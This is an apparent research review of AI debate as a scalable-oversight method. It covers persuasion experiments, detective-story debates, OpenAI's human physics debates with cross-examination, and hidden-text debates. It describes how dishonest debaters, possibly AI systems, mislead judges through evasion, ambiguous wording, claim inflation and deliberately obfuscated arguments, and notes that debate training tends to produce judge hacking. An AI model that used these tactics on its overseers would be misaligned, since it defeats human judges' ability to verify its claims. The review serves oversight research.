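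The researchers also compared the 13 groups of human and AI persuaders in the first two experiments. A group's average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in average persuasiveness between groups (R² = 0.89). This figure does not apply to differences between individual listeners, which are much harder to predict. In a statistical model that included both claims and words, claims had the stronger association with persuasion. This suggests, but does not prove, that claims matter more than length.

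The number of claims alone does not explain why the constrained AI and the coached debaters were equally persuasive. The AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, while the debaters made fewer than five. The debaters may have made more arguments that can't be fact-checked, or chosen their facts better. When the statistical analysis included the constrained AI, humans were an estimated 1.4 points more persuasive than AI systems making the same number of claims, though the interval (−0.1 to 3.0) just includes zero.

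Another experiment shortened an AI's replies without adding a delay. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, had GPT-4 argue with Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. In one condition, the researchers told GPT-4 to keep its replies as short as possible while still being persuasive. The average conversation then had 588 words of AI text instead of 1,226, and 17.7 claims instead of 26.2. Participants' belief, which they rated from 0 to 100, fell by 13.8 points after the short replies and 10.9 after the long ones.

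That difference could easily be chance, and the experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least 6 or 7 points. Still, the result doesn't support the idea that each claim adds a fixed amount. If every claim were worth 0.30 points, having 8.5 fewer would have made the short replies about 2.6 points less effective. The 95% interval for the difference ran from 1.5 points less effective to 6.9 points more effective.

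Costello and colleagues did weaken the effect when they told the AI to persuade people without evidence or reasoned argument. Belief then fell by only 3.8 points. Perhaps an AI that has to drop a third of its claims drops the least persuasive ones, while an AI that has to drop two-thirds must also drop some persuasive ones. Beliefs in conspiracy theories may also respond differently from policy opinions. In a debate, a mild limit on length might therefore hardly reduce the influence of the side with more to say.

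### False claims count too

The most persuasive combination of model, prompt and training in the 2025 experiments moved people by an estimated 15.9 points. According to the version in *Science*, it made 22.5 claims per conversation, of which 30.0%, or about seven, were inaccurate. (The July 2025 preprint gave 22.1 claims and 29.7%.) The averages across all conditions were 5.6 claims per conversation and 16.0% inaccurate, or about one inaccurate claim per conversation.

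Hackenburg and colleagues found no evidence that false claims are more persuasive than true ones, even though an AI can invent exactly the fact it needs. When they told one model, Llama 3.1 405B, to use made-up information, it was 0.73 points less persuasive than with the ordinary information prompt, a difference that could be chance. This was a weak test, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. But across all conditions, too, having more inaccurate claims did not go with more persuasion once the researchers took the total number of claims into account. The errors look more like a by-product of making many claims than the reason those claims persuaded people.

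The 2026 experiments suggest that false claims do not hurt the speaker either. The total number of claims predicted a group's persuasiveness better than the number of accurate claims did (R² of 0.89 against 0.75), though with only 13 groups the difference could be partly luck. Stronger evidence comes from listeners' ratings of whether their partner had "lied or made things up", which had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate. Inaccurate claims were also as strongly associated as accurate ones with listeners feeling they had learned a lot.

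A lie seems to persuade no better than a true statement, but a speaker who need not worry about accuracy can make more statements. A listener who cannot tell true claims from false ones cannot penalise this. No opponent took part in these conversations. An opponent who could tell them apart would have many false claims to expose, and a side that made seven in one conversation would almost always lose under a rule that a single exposed falsehood decides the debate.

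### Three reasons why number might persuade

Hackenburg and colleagues offer three possible explanations for why people who hear more claims change their minds more, but their data cannot show which is correct.

One possible explanation is that each claim adds a little to the case. A listener who hears that a policy would cut waiting times, would save money and has worked well abroad has more reason to support it than someone who hears only that it would save money. If the claims are true and independent, the first listener is right to be more convinced.

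It is also possible that most claims have no effect on a given listener, and that making more of them raises the chance of including one that does. Suppose each claim has a 5% chance of changing a particular listener's mind. There would be a 46% chance that at least one of 12 claims would do so, and an 85% chance with 37 claims. The listener would be responding to a single claim and may not care how many others there were.

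Or listeners may use the number of arguments as a shortcut for judging how strong a case is, as some students with nothing at stake did in Petty and Cacioppo's exam experiment.

The effect of limiting claims depends on which explanation is right. If listeners are swayed by the number of claims itself, an equal limit on both sides removes a misleading signal and loses little. If each claim adds real evidence, the same limit removes some of the evidence the judge needs. If a single argument persuades the judge, a limit mainly helps the side that can guess which argument that will be, so a debater who knows the judge well could win with very few claims.

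An experiment could separate these explanations by adding trivial but true facts to a message, which should persuade people who count claims and leave others mostly unmoved. It could also let listeners choose the topics, which should make a large number of claims less useful if its main advantage is a better chance of including one that persuades the listener.

### From changed opinions to wrong verdicts

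These results do not show how often a large number of claims leads a judge to the wrong answer. Some listeners in the AI conversations may have ended up better informed, while others moved towards a position because of false claims, and both count as persuasion in the data.

The listeners also heard only one side, as in most of the older persuasion experiments. An opponent could refute some of the AI's 37 claims or make as many for the other side, and the two sides' claims might largely cancel out if they had about the same effect. Liu and colleagues' debates about detective stories more closely resemble debates used for oversight, because they have an opponent and a known culprit.

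Most of the persuasion wore off. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues asked 2,782 listeners from the first three experiments for their opinions again, between five and ten months after the conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. More persisted in the 2025 study, where between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. The fading is somewhat reassuring about elections that are months away, but much less so about debate, because the judge gives a verdict as soon as the arguments end.

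## Detective-story debates: giving one side an extra reason

Liu and colleagues at Brown University had people judge debates about who committed the crime in a short detective story with a known culprit. In some debates, one side got an extra reason. Their study is the most direct test so far of whether additional claims win debates.

The stories come from *True Detective* (Del and Fishel, 2022), which collected 191 puzzles from a website to test AI reasoning. Readers there guess the culprit and then see the author's solution. They get 47% right on average, compared with about 24% for random guessing.

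Liu and colleagues used four of these stories. In one, a diamond necklace disappears from the bed of the hostess, Eleanor, during a cocktail party. The thief is Fiona Duncan, and the main clue is that her pointed heels leave marks in thick carpet. For each story, the team paired the culprit with a rival, the innocent suspect whom the website's readers suspected most. In this story, the rival was Colonel Barrow, a clumsy retired officer with very large coat pockets.

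Two language models debated each case, one accusing the culprit and the other the rival. Each gave an opening account of the facts, an argument and a rebuttal. The models could interpret the story's facts but not invent any. The judges read the debate but not the story. Each of the 369 judges decided one debate and earned $4.50, plus a $0.50 bonus for choosing the side that accused the culprit.

Each story had one unaltered debate and 16 altered ones, for a total of 68 debates across all the stories. Each altered debate gave one side one of four advantages: an extra reason (which Liu and colleagues call "verbosity"), technical-sounding jargon, fallacious reasoning, or anchoring, which meant repeatedly returning to a point from the opening. The advantage went to the culprit's accuser in half of the altered debates and to the rival's accuser in the other half.

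### What the extra reason added

In an unaltered debate, the argument has three sentences: the accusation, some facts, and an explanation of why those facts point to the suspect. The extra reason adds two sentences, which give further facts and explain why they separately support the accusation. The rebuttal grows from five sentences to seven, and the two added sentences give a second reason to think the opponent's suspect is innocent. Over the two speeches, the favoured side offers four reasons instead of two, in 12 sentences instead of eight.

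The paper's appendix illustrates this with an invented suspect called Daniel. In the short version, muddy footprints connect Daniel to the garden, which supports the accusation. The long version adds that a broken latch shows someone came in through the rear gate, and that a witness saw Daniel near it.

The latch alone gives no reason to suspect Daniel, but together with the sighting it gives some, so a judge who learned about both and became no more suspicious of him would be ignoring evidence. "Verbosity" is therefore a slightly misleading name, since it usually means using more words to say the same thing.

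### How far verdicts moved

| Advantage | Shift towards the favoured side (points) | 95% interval | p-value | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four pooled | 8.6 | 2.9 to 14.2 | .002 | – |
| Extra reason | 11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 | .052 | .209 |
| Anchoring | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 | .105 | .315 |
| Jargon | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 | .201 | .401 |
| Fallacies | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 | .201 | .401 |

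The first speaker won over 66.9% of judges when that speaker had an advantage and 49.7% when the second speaker had it. Half of this 17.2-point difference gives the pooled figure, an average gain of 8.6 points for the side with the advantage. If the advantages had no effect, a difference this large would occur by chance in only about two of every thousand experiments.

Liu and colleagues got their estimate from a logistic regression, a statistical model that works with odds. The first speaker's estimated odds of winning were 1.56 to 1 when neither side had an advantage, and an advantage multiplied a side's odds by an estimated 1.44. The first speaker's odds therefore rise to about 2.26 to 1 (a 69% chance of winning) with an advantage and fall to about 1.08 to 1 (52%) when the opponent has one.

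Only 72 judges saw a debate with an extra reason, 36 for each side, so that estimate is much less certain. Its p-value of .052 also needs correcting because the team ran four tests. If none of the advantages worked and the tests were independent, there would be about a 19% chance that at least one would pass the usual 5% threshold by luck. The Holm correction allows for this by multiplying the smallest of the four p-values by four, the next by three, and so on, which raises .052 to about .21. Someone who had planned to test only the extra reason could fairly use the uncorrected figure, but even that narrowly misses the threshold.

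The best guess is still that an extra reason has a substantial effect, but the experiment can't rule out that it has none. The pooled result doesn't settle the question, because three-quarters of the judges it includes saw jargon, fallacies or anchoring instead. There is also no sign that an extra reason works better than the other three advantages, since the differences between the four are well within what chance would produce (p = .956).

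Only second speakers gained from an advantage, too. In the unaltered debates, 70.8% of judges chose the first speaker, slightly more than when the first speaker had an advantage. The second speaker's share rose from 29% without an advantage to 50% with one. The regression assumes that an advantage multiplies the odds equally for both speakers. The difference between speakers may be due to chance, since the unaltered debates had only 72 judges.

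### Were the judges wrong to move?

The extra reason was relevant evidence, so it was reasonable for judges to change their views somewhat. A judge who thinks an accusation is 48% likely to be true, then hears evidence that is 1.2 times as likely if the accusation is true as if it is false, should move to 53% and change the verdict. If many judges were that close to undecided, a shift of 11 points would not mean that anyone had overreacted.

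On the other hand, a language model had written two reasons to suspect and two reasons to clear each suspect, guilty or innocent, and the experimenters decided which side could use its second reason. Having more reasons was therefore not evidence that a side was right. The content of a reason could still matter, but a judge who did not know how the debates were made might assume that the other side had nothing more to say.

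The extra reason against Colonel Barrow shows how weak an extra reason could be. It was that he had large pockets, and one judge who saw it chose the colonel because the pockets "provided a better opportunity than the indentations in the carpet". But Eleanor had hung up his coat when he arrived, so he was not wearing it when the necklace disappeared. The plan for the other side's rebuttal included this fact. Because the judge was wrong and cited the extra reason, this looks like a win caused by the number of claims, though the judge might have chosen the colonel anyway.

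The coat helped the opponent only by coincidence, because Liu and colleagues rewrote the favoured side's argument and rebuttal but left the other side's speeches unchanged. The opponent therefore could not reply to the extra reason, and judges may have been responding to an unanswered claim rather than to a larger number of claims. They may also have been responding to length, since the favoured side wrote 50% more sentences.

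The team's selection of debates probably made the effect larger. Six language models judged every altered debate, and the team kept it only if at least one model moved towards the favoured side and none moved away. Otherwise they generated it again. Extra reasons sometimes weaken a case, as the ten reasons to quit smoking seem to have done. This filter would remove most debates where that happened, so a typical extra reason would probably persuade fewer people than the ones in these debates.

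Training could apply a similar filter, since a system rewarded for winning will tend to repeat whatever persuades the judge. Liu and colleagues told their models which tactics to use and did not test whether models would discover them. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), which trained a stronger model under a weaker AI judge, gives some reason to expect that they would. It concludes that "hacking the judge is the default outcome" of debate training unless developers restrict what the debaters can do.

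### Speaking order

Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. The gap was wider in the unaltered debates, at 75% and 32%. Liu and colleagues interpret this as an advantage for the first speaker, and it is about as large as the effect of moving an extra reason from one side to the other.

But they kept the speaking order fixed within each story. The culprit's accuser always went first in two stories and second in the other two, so the comparison is also between different stories. The website's readers, who saw the full text, give a rough idea of how hard each story was:

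| Story | Who spoke first | Readers who chose the culprit over the rival | Debate judges who were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Our Quarterback Is Missing | Culprit's accuser | 84% | 72% |
| The Diamond Necklace | Culprit's accuser | 53% | 66% |
| The Missing Briefcase | Rival's accuser | 58% | 29% |
| The Mystery of the Leprechaun's Trophy | Rival's accuser | 86% | 51% |

(The reader column leaves out readers who chose some other suspect. The last column covers the 242 judges whose written explanations the team analysed.)

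Readers did not find the last two stories harder overall, yet the debate judges did far worse on them. This suggests that order mattered but doesn't prove it. The debates used only selected facts, and in those two stories the selection may have favored the side accusing the rival.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had both debaters write at the same time because an earlier study had found that judges could favour the second speaker. They also showed each debate in both orders, which separates the effect of order from the difficulty of the question.

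Overall, the detective-story judges were right about 52% of the time, hardly better than a coin toss. Human judges have done better in other AI debates. Judges in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) were right 70.1% of the time, and Carro and colleagues' judges improved from 41.3% before a debate to 57.6% after it. People who have almost no idea who is guilty may be unusually easy to sway with one more reason, so an extra reason could have less effect where the evidence is clearer.

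Average accuracy was about 51% in both altered and unaltered debates, because the advantages helped the right side as often as the wrong one.

### Which judges did better?

After giving a verdict, judges said which side had seemed more biased. The 30% who correctly named the favoured side had chosen it less often than the other judges (48% compared with 63%). They were no more accurate, because the favoured side was right about half the time, so distrusting it prevented some mistakes and caused others. Judges may also have been readier to call a side biased because they had just rejected it.

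Judges recognised an extra reason more often than any other advantage. About 21% of those who saw one identified both which side had the advantage and what type it was, compared with about 8% for each of the other types. But 49% of judges also reported bias in the unaltered debates, where there was none.

Judges who based their decision mainly on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for everyone else. Of these 56 judges, 53 had judged one of the two stories that judges got right most often. In the quarterback story, the judges who relied on physical evidence did slightly worse than the rest (63% against 76%). Their whole advantage came from the necklace story, where they were right 85% of the time, compared with 25% for the others.

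In that story, the heel marks were the main evidence against Fiona. Judges who cited physical evidence had mostly accepted the correct side's best argument, so they were right, as one would expect. A story with a planted false clue might give the opposite result. Citing physical evidence also did not protect judges from the advantages, since 69% of the judges who cited it in altered debates chose the favoured side.

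Confident or experienced judges were no more accurate than others. The most confident judges were right less than half the time, and those very familiar with detective stories were right 42% of the time, compared with 58% for those who were not. Carro and colleagues found confidence more informative, as accuracy rose from 61% to 74% when they counted only judges who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100.

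### An experiment that would isolate the number of claims

A cleaner test would add claims that provide no evidence. In a debate over which of two suspects is guilty, these could be facts that are equally true of both. For example, Colonel Barrow and Fiona were both in the apartment, knew Eleanor and left the living room during drinks. If the opening speeches state these facts about both suspects, repeating them about the colonel gives a judge no reason to think he is more likely to be guilty.

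Four conditions would separate the main explanations:

| Condition | Favoured side | Other side |
|---|---|---|
| More claims | Two real reasons and four empty facts in 100 words | Two real reasons in 100 words |
| More claims, with a reply | The same | Two real reasons and a reply to the added facts, in 100 words |
| More words | Two real reasons in 200 words | Two real reasons in 100 words |
| More evidence | Four real reasons in 100 words | Two real reasons in 100 words |

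A shift in the first condition would show that judges respond to the number of claims even when the added ones are worthless and don't make the speech longer. The second would show how much of that shift remains after the other side answers, and the third would measure the effect of length. The last checks that judges respond to real evidence. Without it, the absence of a shift in the first condition might only mean that they weren't paying attention.

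In each condition, the favoured side should accuse the culprit half the time, and within every story each side should speak first half the time. The experimenters should check the debates for accuracy but keep those that fail to persuade. Judges should give a provisional verdict after the opening speeches so that the experimenters can measure how each judge's view changes. Carro and colleagues similarly asked for people's beliefs before the debate. Judges should also say which claims decided their verdict, which would help show whether one claim persuaded them or the number of claims did. *A Data Blueprint for Adjudicating AI Debate*, by Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, recommends recording such reasons alongside the full debate and its evidence.

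The sample size can be estimated from the 2026 results, in which the extra-reason estimate had a standard error of 5.8 points with 72 judges. An 80% chance of detecting a true shift of 5 points requires a standard error of about 1.8, which takes roughly 750 judges. Detecting a 5-point difference between two conditions, such as the effect of allowing a reply, takes about twice as many judges in each condition, or 1,500. The four conditions would need around 6,000 people, slightly fewer than took part in Hackenburg and colleagues' comparison of AI with expert persuaders. Paying them at the rates Liu and colleagues used would cost at most $30,000 before recruitment fees.

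Four stories would be too few, however many people took part. If the true shift varied from story to story with a standard deviation of 10 points, using only four would add an error of about 5 points. With 60 stories, the error would fall to about 1.3 points, and each story would need only 25 judges per condition.

The results would also help choose a rule. If empty claims win votes only when the opponent doesn't answer them, guaranteeing the opponent time to reply may be enough. If they still win votes after a reply, the protocol would need a claim budget or a different instruction to judges.

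## OpenAI's physics debates: cross-examination and arguments too long to check

In the detective-story debates, the side without the extra reason had no chance to answer it. In 2019 and 2020, a team at OpenAI ran debates in which each side could answer anything the other said, but judges still could not reliably find the truth.

Elizabeth Barnes, Paul Christiano, Long Ouyang and Geoffrey Irving used people in place of AI systems. Two debaters who understood a physics question argued in front of a judge who did not. The honest debater defended the correct answer, and the dishonest debater defended a wrong one by any means the rules allowed. If a set of rules did not let a layperson reward honest physicists, it would probably not work on an AI that knew more physics than anyone.

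The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles. One is about what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside it melts. The level stays the same, because floating ice pushes aside its own weight of water and the air weighs almost nothing. Barnes and colleagues wanted questions that attentive judges often got wrong, that debaters reliably got right, and that no single decisive argument would settle. A question about slinkies caused trouble because the team could see what happened in videos but couldn't find a convincing explanation for it.

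At first the debaters took turns writing up to 350 characters, and the team planned to show the transcripts to workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. These workers tended to rush, but the debates were still unreliable with smart, motivated judges who could question the debaters and spent about an hour on each debate. The team then set a target for judges to find the right answer more than 90% of the time in at most 10 minutes. They ran debates, mostly among themselves, looked for tricks that helped the dishonest side, wrote a rule against each one and tried again.

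### Dishonest tactics and the rules against them

Evasion was an early problem. In one debate about floating ice, the honest debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the ice had frozen with uneven density. The dishonest debater pretended not to understand and asked a new question instead. Judges struggled to track which objections each side had answered, and debaters often repeated the most convincing part of their case.

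The team responded by dividing the debate into rounds. Both debaters write at the same time. Each supports an answer with two to four claims, in no more than 250 characters (about 40 words), and then has another 250 characters for objections to the other side's argument. A debater who faces an objection must concede it or challenge it. One challenged objection becomes the subject of the next round. The debate ends after a fixed number of rounds or when no challenged objections are left. The judge then decides who won the last round, which should be about one narrow point, and that debater wins the debate.

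A dishonest debater could also mislead by breaking the problem down in the wrong way and then making claims that were each true but pointed to the wrong answer. The honest debater spent the debate attacking this case and never presented a better one. Under the new rules, both debaters have to make a case for their own answer, and both can attack the other's. *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano's follow-up report of December 2020, describes a further rule. Every round includes the question of which answer is better, given everything both sides have said in that round. An honest debater who cannot fault any single claim can choose this question for the next round and explain there why the claims are misleading.

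Dividing the debate into rounds let a dishonest debater stall by repeatedly steering the debate to the same pointless question, so that it never reached anything the judge could decide. The team therefore required debaters to give up a small part of their score to choose the subject of the next round. This works only if the honest debater knows where the opponent's mistake is. That debater can then choose the subject several times, expose the mistake, and win back more points than they lost, while a dishonest debater with no mistake to expose loses points and gains nothing.

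The team needed a different scoring system to deal with overconfident debaters. Suppose the honest debater correctly says that a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and the dishonest debater says 99.99%. If the judge picks whoever was closer, the dishonest debater wins 98 times in 100. The team instead scored debaters by the logarithm of the probability they had given to what turned out to be true, which penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Over 100 such claims, the dishonest debater gains about 2 points relative to the honest one on the 98 true claims but loses more than 10 on the two false ones.

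The team eventually went back to recruiting judges online, but screened them to find careful readers who weren't physicists. Judges had to answer all five questions on a critical-reasoning test correctly and get at least one question wrong on an easy physics quiz. By August 2020, they had five minutes to judge the final round.

### Questioning an earlier copy of the opponent

Short rounds made it easier to exploit ambiguous words. One debate was about an iceberg containing an air bubble and floating in a tub. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower, so its displacement (the volume below the waterline) increases and the tub overflows. "The iceberg" could mean the ice alone or the ice and the air together. More ice ends up below the waterline, but it takes up space the air used to fill, so the total volume below the waterline stays the same and the tub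 does not overflow.

The opponent could say that "the iceberg" meant only the ice when the honest debater denied that the displacement increased, but that the phrase included the air when the honest debater denied that the tub would overflow. This switch was hard to explain in 250 characters, and the explanation did not reliably convince judges.

The team's solution was a form of cross-examination designed for software. The system saves a copy of a debater each time the debater writes something. The opponent can later choose a phrase and ask the copy saved just after writing it a question of up to 200 characters. That copy has no record of anything that happened after it was saved, so it cannot tell which part of the argument is under attack. A witness in court, by contrast, has heard the earlier questions and may guess where they are leading.

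In the iceberg debate, the honest debater asks whether "the iceberg's displacement" includes the air. If the copy says no, the honest debater attacks the conclusion, because the tub overflows only if the total displacement rises. If the copy says yes, the honest debater attacks the premise, because the air escapes instead of sinking with the ice.

The copy could try to keep both meanings open by answering at random. But the rules let the honest debater ask the same question about ten times, each time from the same saved copy, and show the judge any of the answers. If the copy picks each meaning half the time, the chance that ten answers all agree is only 1 in 512, so the honest debater will almost always have a contradiction to show the judge. If the copy refuses to answer, the honest debater can show the judge the refusal.

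Barnes told the podcast host Filan (2021) that the team first considered making debaters list, before the debate, every claim they might need. This was impractical because an opponent can always ask about something not on the list. Saved copies hold debaters to what they meant earlier without a list.

The team could not copy its human debaters, so it devised two substitutes for copying. If a debater gave an unexpected answer when questioned about a phrase, the two sides could replay the debate from the round where the phrase first appeared. This relied on good faith, since a losing debater could keep asking to go back. Alternatively, each debater could have a teammate who saw only the early part of the debate and answered from that.

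Barnes and colleagues wrote that cross-examination seemed to help in several practical examples, but they did not measure how much it improved verdicts. The detective-story debates weakly suggest that contradictions matter to judges. Liu and colleagues report that only two of the eight judges who based their decision on inconsistencies chose the side with the added advantage, compared with 119 of the other 188. Eight judges are too few to show much, and they may have been more careful readers anyway.

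Cross-examination stops a debater from inflating the number of claims by using one vague sentence as several different claims. It also saves the judge time, because the questioning happens outside the debate and the judge reads only the answers that a debater quotes. It does not stop a debater from giving many reasons that are clear and true but weak. The limit of four claims a round restricts these within each round, but not across the whole argument.

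### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

If each claim rests on two others, an argument seven rounds deep has 2⁷, or 128, claims at the bottom, and the judge sees only the path to one of them. This was enough in the 2018 proposal's example about counting primes, because Bob always knew which half of the range Alice had counted wrongly, but the physics debaters did not always know which part of an argument was wrong.

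Barnes ran into this while arguing both sides of a question about how far water squirts from two pipes. Barnes believed that without friction the distances had to be equal, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. Arguing the dishonest side, Barnes used Bernoulli's principle (pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster) to claim that one pipe would squirt farther. On the honest side, Barnes was fairly sure this argument was wrong but could not find the mistake.

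The honest side could still have used the perpetual motion argument, which is simpler and perhaps more convincing. But the judge would then have had to weigh two whole arguments against each other, whereas debate is supposed to reduce the dispute to one small point.

Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem and described how to create it deliberately. Suppose the dishonest debater must defend a false answer, F. The debater picks a related statement, A, that seems about equally likely to be true or false, and claims both that A is true and that A implies F. These claims cannot both be right, because F would then be true, but neither debater knows which one is wrong.

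The dishonest debater then defends each claim the same way, using new statements that neither side can settle. There are now four claims, one of them false, and the next round makes eight. An honest debater who has to guess at every split has a 1 in 128 chance of reaching the false claim after seven rounds.

Cross-examination does not help, because the dishonest debater can answer every question clearly and consistently. The debater does not know where the flaw is, so it is not hiding the location.

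### Checking five steps out of a hundred

Some arguments fail if any single step is wrong. If such an argument has 100 steps and exactly one of them, chosen at random, is wrong, a judge who checks five steps has a 5% chance of finding the error. The other 95% of the time, the judge sees five correct steps, just as they would if the whole argument were sound.

Five correct steps are therefore very weak evidence. A judge who first thought the argument was equally likely to be sound or to contain one flaw should now be about 51% confident that it is sound. To reach 90%, the judge must check 89 steps without finding an error, which is almost the whole argument. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a later theoretical treatment, reaches the same conclusion about a debater. If exactly one answer is wrong and neither side knows which, the debater has to check every answer, and debate no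 longer saves any work.

Random checks work much better on an argument whose conclusion would still hold despite a few mistakes. If it takes 20 wrong steps out of 100 to overturn the conclusion, checking five steps at random will find at least one of the 20 about 68% of the time. Barnes and Christiano concluded that judges could trust arguments short enough to check or robust to a few errors, but they thought many important decisions depended on arguments that were neither.

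The judge cannot tell from the debaters' statements whether the argument is flawed or sound. An honest opponent of a flawed argument says that there must be an error somewhere but cannot find it, and a dishonest opponent can say the same about a sound argument. A judge who trusts any argument that nobody has refuted will therefore accept the flawed one, and a judge who distrusts long arguments will reject the sound one.

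Honest arguments can easily be that long. Barnes and Christiano wrote out less than half of each of two honest arguments about physics puzzles, and each part had about 30 claims. In many places the judge would have needed to be at least 99% sure of a claim to side with the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable. Even that might not be enough for the whole argument, because if a judge is 99% sure of each of 100 steps and the possible errors are independent, the chance that every step is right is only 37%.

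Judges could avoid confident mistakes by reporting that they are unsure, as Michael and colleagues recommend for confusing debates. But a dishonest debater who cannot win can then force a draw. Barnes told Filan that the team worried about draws as much as dishonest wins, because a method that usually ended in a draw would be useless.

Readers of *Debate update* suggested other solutions. One was for both debaters to write out their complete arguments before the debate, so that each could search the other's for contradictions and gaps. This works if the arguments are short enough, but debate is meant for arguments too long to write out. Another was to hold a separate debate about whether an argument looked deliberately obfuscated. Barnes agreed that this was the obvious next step. But a physicist may distrust an argument only because similar approaches have turned out messy before, and a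 judge who has never solved a physics problem cannot evaluate that experience.

### Why this is not a Gish gallop

Gish gallops and obfuscated arguments both use a large number of claims, but in a Gish gallop the opponent knows what is wrong and runs out of time. An opponent who needs 40 seconds per claim could refute a gallop of 30 claims in 20 minutes. Extra time helps much less against an obfuscated argument, because the opponent has to find the flaw and may need to check nearly every step.

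A rule that debaters lose if one of their claims is shown to be false helps against a Gish gallop but not against an obfuscated argument, because the opponent can't point to a specific false claim.

A galloper's claims are also mostly separate reasons, whereas an obfuscated argument depends on every step, so one error would refute it if anyone could find it. A claim budget for the whole argument would rule out long obfuscated arguments, but also long sound ones.

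### How often do such arguments appear?

The OpenAI team's evidence is mostly a collection of examples. Barnes and Christiano reported that, as far as they could tell, they could build an obfuscated argument for every physics question they had been studying. They published three of these arguments, about an iceberg, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. They also gave examples from debates without formal rounds, but it was less clear that obfuscation helped dishonest debaters there, because they could already evade questions and change definitions.

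Barnes told Filan that the team had not "robustly experimentally shown" that the tactic works. They had written the arguments, looked them over and judged them hard to refute. When a reader asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws, Barnes replied that they had not done so systematically. A better physicist might have found them quickly. But Barnes also thought that people might be naturally poor at this tactic and that AI systems might be better at it.

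In August 2020, Barnes advertised for people who were good at physics and deception to play the dishonest side against trained honest debaters. This could have tested the rules against outsiders who wanted to break them. But the report that followed in December gave examples without win rates.

Later experiments with human judges have found little sign of obfuscated arguments. Michael and colleagues did not find them to be a significant problem in debates about hidden short stories. They examined every debate between human debaters that the judge got wrong, about 24 out of 154, and labelled one of these (4%) as hard to follow even for an attentive judge. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), which also used hidden stories, 9% of the debates that judges got wrong were confusing. Judges were wrong in 12% of all debates, so confusing debates that ended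 in a wrong verdict made up about 1% of the total.

These figures are only a rough guide, because a debate can be hard to follow for many reasons, and an obfuscated argument can seem clear when each step looks reasonable. Both studies more often attributed a wrong verdict to the correct side's failure to respond properly to its opponent (21% and 26% of wrong verdicts). Some of those debaters may have been unable to find a flaw, but others may have argued badly.

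There are also reasons to expect few obfuscated arguments in these experiments. Debaters could quote the story, so a short passage could often settle a dispute. Michael and colleagues point out that the OpenAI debates had no such evidence and that their own judges could question the debaters throughout. Carro and colleagues gave each debater only three turns of up to 100 words, which left little room for a long chain of reasoning.

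None of this shows what would happen if training rewarded debaters for finding the tactic. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) still treats obfuscated arguments as the main way debate could fail to match the result of a full check. According to *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), a newer protocol called prover-estimator debate avoids the problem only for questions that split into sufficiently stable parts.

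A fairly simple experiment could test this directly. One group of experts would write long arguments for known answers, half of them sound and half with a flaw that the writers could not locate. Other experts would then get different amounts of time to look for errors. If they found most of the flaws in an hour, longer debates might solve the problem. If they found few and objected to the sound arguments as often as to the flawed ones, extra time would not help, and a judge would have no good reason to prefer the sound arguments.

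## Debates about a hidden text: short turns and checked quotations

The debaters in OpenAI's physics experiments had no evidence they could show the judge, so a dispute could end with two experts contradicting each other in front of someone who knew no physics. In another group of experiments, the debaters can quote from a text. Both read a short story that the judge has not read, then argue for different answers to a question about it. They know more than the judge only because they have read the story. This expertise is narrow, but it is easy to create with ordinary people, and the experimenters know which answer is right.

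Most of these experiments use QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice reading tests on stories about 5,000 words long. The stories are mainly mid-twentieth-century science fiction, so judges can rarely guess the answers from general knowledge. The experimenters keep the right answer and a tempting wrong one, and assign one to each side.

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, gave each side one speech. Later that year, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, added a round of replies. Michael and colleagues then let debates continue for as long as the judge wanted, and Khan and colleagues, in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, replaced the human debaters with AI systems. Their claim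 budgets were:

| Study | Text per turn for each side | Quotations per turn | Turns per side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one turn | 500 characters | 1 to 3, up to 250 characters each, on top of the text | 1 |
| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | The same openings, then a counter-argument | The same, then optional extras | 2 |
| Michael and colleagues | 750 characters | Up to 250 of the 750 characters | Until the judge stops (2.7 on average) |
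| Khan and colleagues | 150 words | Software checks each one | 3 |

### One turn, two turns and no gain

In the one-turn study, the 194 Mechanical Turk judges could open the story, but they had only 90 seconds to look at everything on the screen. Some saw just the story. Others also saw quotations chosen by the writers on each side, and a third group saw the quotations and the arguments. The 14 writers were experienced freelancers who earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer. The bonus was five times larger for a wrong answer, because wrong answers are harder to defend.

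Quotations made judges more accurate, but adding arguments did not improve on that. About half of the questions had a wrong answer that passed both of the researchers' tests for being tempting. Judges got these questions right 68.0% of the time with the story alone, 73.3% with quotations, and 71.7% with quotations and arguments.

Parrish and colleagues also compared how often judges chose an answer after reading the arguments with how often other judges chose it after seeing only the story. The difference in an answer's favor grew by 1.2 percentage points for every 10 extra words in its argument and by 4.2 points for each extra quotation. At these rates, an 80-word argument would gain about 5 points over a 40-word one, and three quotations would gain about 8 points over one. Arguments for right and wrong answers did not differ significantly in length, so a longer argument was no sign that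 its side was right.

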